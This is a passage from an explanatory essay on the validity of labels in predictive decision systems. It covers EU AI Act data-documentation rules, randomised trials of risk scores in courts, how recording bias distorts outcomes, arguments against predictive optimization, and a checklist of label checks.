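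Building several ground truths costs much more than filling in a form. Högberg and colleagues accept this but want teams to weigh the cost against the harm of overestimating a model's performance. A small project could relabel a sample in two ways before deciding whether to relabel everything.

Documenting a labeling decision doesn't by itself let users reverse it. The mushroom dataset's page explains that the makers merged the two classes, but a reader who objects still can't separate them. Denton and colleagues similarly argue that showing people how a system works does little good if they can't change it. Dataset makers should therefore keep the original categories and let users merge them.

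### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will soon legally require part of this documentation for some systems. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers' data practices must cover labelling, the origin of the data, possible biases and any gaps that prevent compliance. They must also cover how developers formulate assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who uses arrests to measure crime would have to state that assumption.

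The article doesn't explicitly require developers to test the assumption, but it does require data to be relevant and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The short summary above the legal text omits "to the best extent possible", but the summary isn't binding. If a developer used arrests to measure crime, a strict regulator could argue that the data aren't relevant to the system's purpose, while a lenient one might accept the assumption if it is written down.

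A separate part of the Act, on the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, requires technical documentation to describe, where relevant, how developers obtained, selected and labelled the data.

These duties do not yet apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording on assumptions and errors.

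### Measuring what happens to people

Even good labels can't show whether a system helps anyone. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a predictive system is a change of policy, so its developers should compare what happens to people with and without it. A prediction has no effect unless someone acts on it. In one large pilot, caseworkers mostly disregarded the suggestions they received about which programme would best help each jobseeker.

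The best comparison is usually a randomised trial. One in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured the effect of showing judges a risk score, which a test of the score's accuracy could not have done. Researchers calculated the score for every defendant over 30 months, but showed it to the judge in only a random selection of cases. Seeing the score made little difference to the judges' decisions overall or to what defendants did afterwards.

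The trial may have understated the effect of routine use. Liu and colleagues point out that judges are more likely to ignore information that they see only some of the time. A trial with enough judges could avoid this by showing some judges every score and others none. People can also behave differently because they know they are in a trial.

An organisation that plans to introduce a system everywhere can still learn something from a staged rollout, introducing it in a few offices at a time, preferably in random order, and comparing them with offices that are still waiting. Comparing one place before and after the change is weaker because other things change too. For instance, courts often adopt risk scores during wider reforms, so a fall in the jail population may have little to do with the scores.

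Before-and-after studies can still reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. In 2011, Kentucky told judges to give more weight to a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Judges became more lenient, but White defendants benefited more than Black defendants at the same risk level.

#### Trials also depend on labels

A trial's outcome measure may be a faulty label. Random assignment helps if the fault affects both groups equally. Suppose 30% of people reoffend without the system and 24% with it, and the police record half of all offenders in each group. The recorded rates are then 15% and 12%. The recorded difference is 3 percentage points instead of 6, but it still correctly shows that fewer people reoffend with the system.

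Comparing recorded rates can mislead if the system changes what gets recorded. For example, the system might place more people under supervision, so that officials now detect 70% of offenders in that group. The recorded rates would then be 15% without the system and 16.8% with it, and a system that reduces crime would appear to increase it. A care programme could look harmful for the same reason if closer attention leads to more diagnoses. Researchers should therefore include an outcome measured the same way in both groups, such as survey answers.

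Trials also need many participants to detect small effects, and some would be unethical, such as one that withdrew life support at random to evaluate a prediction.

### Deciding not to build the system

A team that finds no adequate label and can't run a useful trial should consider stopping. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* offers questions for deciding whether and how to build a system. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It examines eight applications that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, such as tools for bail and child welfare. It raises seven objections, including that the model predicts something other than what the decision-maker cares about, that people's lives are hard to predict, and that those affected can't effectively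 challenge the result.

All seven objections applied to all eight applications, and redesigning the systems didn't easily remove them. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default unless their developers show how they avoid these flaws.

Eight applications that the researchers picked themselves can't show that every such system is flawed. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how serious it is or that the alternative is better. But it makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers, because they have the data and can run the tests, while the people being scored usually can't.

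#### The reply that people use the same records

Refusing to build a system doesn't keep faults in the records out of the decision. If a county rejects a risk score, a judge still has to decide whom to release, using the same arrest record. Liu and colleagues stress that the fair comparison is with whatever an organisation would otherwise do, which may be to apply rough priority rules or rely on one official's discretion. They also cite decades of studies in which statistical predictions usually matched or beat those of human experts.

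This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human decisions are sound, but it doesn't show that the system is better. Many studies that compare people with models score both against recorded outcomes, which favours a model that has learned the bias in those records. A judge may also treat an arrest as weak evidence and ask what happened, whereas a model trained on re-arrest learns to predict the arrest itself. Some judges don't ask, and their inconsistencies are harder to audit than a model's. A county should test both the judges and the model against the best available evidence about the target.

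An organisation may also have options besides the proposed system and current practice. Wisconsin built a system to predict which pupils would drop out of school, and an observational study found that it had little or no effect. Information about schools and districts was as useful as individual risk scores for choosing where to offer help. Liu and colleagues note that when help is very scarce, providing more of it may do more good than choosing the recipients more precisely. An organisation can also hold a lottery, for which it must decide who is eligible but need not predict which eligible people will do best.

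The case against building a system is strongest when different defensible labels lead to opposite decisions about the same people and nobody can find out which decisions are right. Both conditions hold when a system predicts recovery to guide the withdrawal of life support, and mistakes there are irreversible. The health-care programme was different because the hospital already had records that made a better label than cost.

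### Checks to make before relying on the labels

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| State the target separately from the label | Nobody on the team can describe a case in which the two would differ |
| Count everyone about whom someone made a decision | Many people have no label, and nobody knows what happened to them |
| Ask people who know the situation to read some cases | They keep pointing out facts that change the answer and aren't in the file |
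| Relabel some older cases by today's standards | Many answers change, or the old labels have no dates |
| Relabel an audit sample | Reviewers find errors concentrated in one group or kind of case |
| Repeat the analysis with another defensible set of labels | The best model changes, or the same people get opposite decisions |
| Give the documentation to someone outside the team | They can't tell which uses the labels are unfit for |
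| Compare people's outcomes with and without the system | The model scores well, but people are no better off |
| Compare the system with a simpler rule or more resources | The alternative does at least as much good for the same cost |
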